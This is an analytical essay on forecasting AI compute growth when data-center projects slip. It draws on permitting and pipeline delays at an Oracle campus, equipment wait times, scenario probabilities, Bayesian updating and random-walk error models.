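The campus was to run on two gas-fired power systems of its own. In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits, keeping each system's promised emissions just below the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated in December that one system could emit about twice its promised limit. On March 23, 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing.

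The turbines were also a problem. The application for one of the systems listed 34 of them, with the exact models "depending on availability for purchase." On April 27 Oracle withdrew both applications and proposed replacing the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit much less.

But fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline. A contract called for one by August 15, 2026. On March 20 the state refused to let it cross public land, and in April federal staff objected that it lacked a historic preservation approval. The deadline for resolving the objection passed on May 13. Two days later, federal regulators began a full review, which made the August date impossible.

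On June 10, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. In September, Epoch AI projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the fourth quarter of 2028. The estimates can't all be right, since a site without power until 2029 can't run millions of chips in 2028. If SemiAnalysis is correct, the site will get its first power more than two years late.

One site's pipeline is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but its underlying problem is common. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites plan to use their own gas plants. According to Patrizio, Currence found that projects generating some or all of their power on site make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. If permits and pipelines regularly delay these projects, the delays will affect a much larger share of total capacity than of facilities.

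### Waiting times for equipment and power

Companies order much of a data center's electrical equipment years before they need it, so longer delivery times can signal a slowdown before construction schedules do.

| Item | Reported wait | Date of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128–144 weeks (about 2.5–2.8 years) | Early 2026 | Introl |
| Switchgear, which controls and protects circuits | 45–80 weeks | Early 2026 | Introl |
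| Bushings for transformer tap changers | 3–5 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Main equipment lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbines ordered in 2025 | Delivery in 2028–2030 | Spring 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Grid connections in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

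The transformer and switchgear figures come from Introl's blog post *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl sells to the industry, so its figures are less reliable than a survey of manufacturers would be.

A long wait for equipment slows growth only if the wait keeps getting longer. If transformers always take three years, a company can order them three years ahead and receive more every year. If the wait instead grows by three months each year, orders placed a year apart arrive 15 months apart, which gives a slope of 0.25, the same as the stretching schedule at the start of this section. Companies can avoid the slowdown by placing larger orders or ordering further ahead.

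The useful indicator is therefore how much the wait for the same item changes from year to year, but most published figures give the wait at only one date. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that equipment waits have stabilized somewhat over the past year, while waits for grid connections have lengthened. This suggests that the grid is now more likely than equipment to lengthen construction schedules further.

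Equipment waits are unlikely to shorten soon, because new factories take two to three years to build. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia that it doesn't expect to open until 2028. Until then, manufacturers give priority to customers who pay in advance. Large cloud companies can do this more easily than new developers, so the same shortage may delay a small developer's site by a year without delaying Amazon's.

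Many companies are also avoiding the longest waits. Some order transformers before finishing a site's design, buy from Chinese manufacturers or use prefabricated sections that need fewer workers to assemble. Others generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid, though they may then have to wait for turbines or face permit and pipeline delays like those Oracle had in New Mexico.

The number of projects waiting for a grid connection is a poor indicator of how long real projects wait for power. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was reviewing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. By SemiAnalysis's count, 311 gigawatts of that was for data centers that will probably never exist. When Texas began to require a fee and proof that developers controlled their sites, speculative requests slowed. A shorter queue after such a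 change would not mean that real projects were getting power sooner. To measure that, a forecaster needs the time between application and connection for sites that have opened.

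## Putting delays into a forecast

To include a delay in a forecast, a forecaster has to know whether the starting figures already allow for it and judge how likely the delay is to be a one-time slip rather than part of a slowdown.

### Counting each delay once

A trend line fitted to compute that companies have delivered already includes the usual delays. If deliveries have always come three months after their planned dates, extending the line assumes that future deliveries will be three months late too. The forecaster should adjust only for the part of a delay that is longer than usual. Announced plans include no delays, so a forecast built from them should move the planned dates back by the full expected delay.

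Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year and always arrives three months late. The company has 100 units now and will have 400 in a year if nothing changes. Its plan for that date is 566 units, the amount it will have three months later.

| Starting point | Forecast with no discount | Forecast with three months subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in past deliveries | 400 | 283 |
| Announced plans | 566 | 400 |

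A forecast that uses the plan without subtracting any delay is 41% too high. The trend already includes the usual delay, so subtracting it again makes the forecast 29% too low. If deliveries are about to be five months late instead of the usual three, the forecaster should subtract two months from the trend or five from the plan. Both methods give 317 units.

Which delays a trend includes depends on what the data measure. Epoch AI fits its trend for the largest data center only to sites already operating and lists future sites separately, so the trend reflects past delays in chips, buildings and power. Its chip sales data leave out the wait for installation, so anyone who uses them to forecast how much compute will be running has to allow for that wait separately.

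The right discount for announced plans is harder to estimate. Semafor reported that 36% of the projects due in 2025 were late or quietly changed their dates. If those projects held 36% of planned capacity and slipped by six months on average, the discount on a plan for fourfold growth would be 18%. But the six-month figure is only an assumption, and early projects need a larger discount than advanced ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits.

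Some errors come from misreading the plan, and a discount for delays can't correct them. Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus but planned to open only 50 megawatts of it in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates listed all 1.2 gigawatts for that year, 24 times the planned amount.

Analysts' forecasts often already include a discount for delays, and SemiAnalysis's does. Subtracting Sightline Climate's estimate of delays to announced projects from SemiAnalysis's forecast would count many of the same delays twice.

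HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) deals with a similar problem in project costs. In one example, planners expect an unusual engineering project to cost £100 million and add an allowance of £66 million because such estimates tend to be too low. They then spend £10 million to prevent a specific problem that would have cost £30 million, and cut the allowance to £36 million. Keeping the full allowance would mean budgeting for a problem they had already prevented. Likewise, if waiting for transformers usually delays a developer's sites but the developer already has them, its plans need a smaller discount.

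### Three scenarios for five years

The next step is to allow for new delays. The example below starts from a fitted trend of fourfold annual growth, which already reflects the usual delays. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Years from now | No new slip (40%) | Six-month level shift (35%) | Growth falls to threefold (25%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
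| 2 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 27 | 32 | 44 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 243 | 512 | 650 |

The numbers are multiples of today's compute. After one year, the level shift is the worst case, with twice today's compute instead of three times. The slowdown becomes worse than the level shift after about 2.4 years, and is much worse by year five. A forecaster therefore can't label one scenario "pessimistic" without giving a date.

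The median is the middle of the distribution. There is a 25% chance of 243-fold growth and a 60% chance of 512-fold growth or less, so the five-year median is 512. The mean weights each result by its probability:

0.40 × 1,024 + 0.35 × 512 + 0.25 × 243 ≈ 650

The mean is higher because the scenario without a slip has much more compute than the others. That scenario has a 40% probability but contributes 63% of the mean. The mean is better for estimating average needs, such as how much electricity to expect across many similar forecasts, while the median is better for a single forecast that should be too high about as often as too low.

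With only three scenarios, the median can jump. If the probability of no slip rose from 40% to just over 50%, the median would double to 1,024, while the mean would rise by only about 10%.

The median and the mean are poor guides to how bad the worst case is. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho forecast a delay from 2030 to about 2035. The same growth would then take about twice as long, as it would if growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year. If the slowdown scenario were that severe, compute would grow only 32-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. The median would still be 512, and the mean would fall only to about 600. A forecaster should therefore report the low scenario and its probability as well as the average.

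### Updating the probabilities

If a generation of chips then arrives late, that rules out the first scenario but fits both of the others, since a three-month slip in every generation can produce threefold growth. The probability of a level shift rises from 35% to 58%, and the probability of a slowdown rises from 25% to 42%.

Over the year after the slip, the forecaster measures 3.6-fold growth, with a standard error of 0.1 orders of magnitude. That is closer to fourfold than to threefold growth, but the error is large. To update by Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds of the two explanations by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurement is under one explanation than under the other.

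On a logarithmic scale, 3.6 is 0.046 below 4 and 0.079 above 3, or 0.46 and 0.79 standard errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is:

e^((0.79² − 0.46²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.2

A year of data raises the probability of a level shift only slightly, from 58% to 63% (odds of 35:25 to about 43:25). The mean five-year forecast across the two scenarios also barely changes, from 400-fold to 413-fold growth.

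| Measured growth | Probability of a level shift, error of 0.1 | Probability of a level shift, error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 39% | 6% |
| 3.46 | 58% | 58% |
| 3.6 | 63% | 76% |
| 4.0 | 75% | 97% |

A result of 3.46 favors neither explanation because it is halfway between 3 and 4 on a logarithmic scale. Even a result of exactly 4.0 leaves a one-in-four chance of a slowdown if the error is 0.1, but with half that error, the same result would nearly rule out a slowdown.

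An error of 0.1 is realistic, because most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.1 for one estimate. Growth calculated from two such estimates would have an error of about 0.15 if their errors were independent. If both estimates are too high for the same reason, the errors partly cancel.

More precise data don't help distinguish a one-time delay from slower growth if both predict the same result. For example, either a lull before the launch of Nvidia's Rubin chips or a lasting slowdown could explain the recent weakness in chip sales that Epoch AI noted, so sales after the launch are much better evidence.

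Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. In early 2026, Axios, Semafor and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) all covered the same Sightline report. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that Bloomberg used the firm's data in April, and that several other outlets then ran their own versions. If the original estimate favors one explanation by 1.5 to 1, treating four articles about it as independent would wrongly raise the ratio to about 5 to 1.

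### How uncertainty grows with time

Each scenario gives one number for each date, but growth would vary from year to year even if a forecaster chose the right scenario. A forecaster can use the random-walk model, in which shocks never fade, to see how much this variation matters.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested such a model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and DNA sequencing. Each forecast started from a past date, used the average progress over the previous five yearly changes, and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. Comparing 6,391 of these forecasts with actual costs showed how quickly the errors grew.

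If the shocks are independent, the model predicts:

typical error = K × √(h + h²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate average growth. The h under the square root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which compounds every year. With five past changes, the two terms contribute equally to a five-year forecast, and the growth-rate error contributes more to longer forecasts.

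The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was roughly twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by assuming that 63% of each year's shock is repeated the following year. They chose that percentage to fit the errors, but the same value worked at nearly all horizons. The repetition may come partly from the data, since many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, which can make changes in neighboring years look related.

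The table applies both versions to compute, with five past changes and a K of 0.1 orders of magnitude. By comparison, K was about 0.10 for the cost of transistors and 0.17 for DRAM, a common type of computer memory.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, partly repeated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 5 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.5 |
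| 10 | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 5.2 |

A single trend line predicts 1,024-fold growth in five years. With independent shocks, the model gives about a two-thirds chance that growth will be between 490-fold and 2,100-fold. That range includes the level-shift result of 512-fold, so it already covers small delays that add up to six months over five years. Only a large, sudden delay needs its own scenario. Losing six months in a single year, for example, would be unusual because it is three times the typical yearly shock.

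The model assumes that average growth stays the same. If growth falls to threefold a year, a forecast based on fourfold growth is too high by a factor of 4.2 after five years, about twice the typical error in the table. New data correct the estimate slowly. Two years after the change, the average over the last five years is still 3.6-fold, and it takes another three years to reach threefold.

A one-time delay causes the opposite mistake, a forecast that is too low. Six months without growth hold the five-year average growth rate down to about 3.5-fold until the delay is more than five years in the past.

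Farmer and Lafond's results give some support for assuming stable growth. Their forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which would be unlikely if the average rate of progress had changed often. Some of the technologies did have breaks in their trends, and the measured forecast errors include the effects of those breaks. But Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 other technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. Excluding them may make technological progress look more predictable than it is.

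Compute is also a quantity, while Farmer and Lafond studied costs. They warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Wind power's growth rate changed sharply in about 1988, and a forecast of nuclear power based on its production in 1980 would have been far too high. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a K of about 0.36. The ranges in the table are therefore probably too narrow for compute growing fourfold a year.

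Using a second forecasting method may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which links a technology's cost to how much of it people have made so far. In the vast majority of cases, both methods were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

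A better approach is to keep the three scenarios and put a random-walk range around each one. The scenarios cover large delays and changes in the growth rate, while the ranges cover ordinary variation.

### A procedure for new delays

When news of a delay arrives, a forecaster can work through five steps:

1. **Choose the series.** Use the growth factor for the quantity in the forecast, and check which delays its past data already include. The choice can matter more than the delay. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of chips grew 2.6-fold.
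2. **Identify the late ingredient.** Find out whether chips, buildings or power are late, and how much of the capacity is affected. Apply the shortfall formula only to that part, after subtracting the usual delay if the forecast already includes it.
3. **Classify the delay.** Compare old and new schedules to see whether later deliveries have kept their dates, moved by the same amount or moved by more.
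4. **Assign probabilities.** Include the chance that the company makes up the delay. Calculate the result of each scenario on the date that matters.
5. **State which observation would change them.** Choose the observation and its date in advance, and check that the scenarios predict clearly different results.

For the largest data center, the projected records from October 2027 to May 2028 look like a one-time delay of six or seven months. A good test is the opening of the new buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, projected for May 2028. If they open on time at full capacity, the record will still be about six months behind. If the opening slips to November and no other site takes the record first, it will be about a year behind, and a slowdown will be more likely than it seems now.
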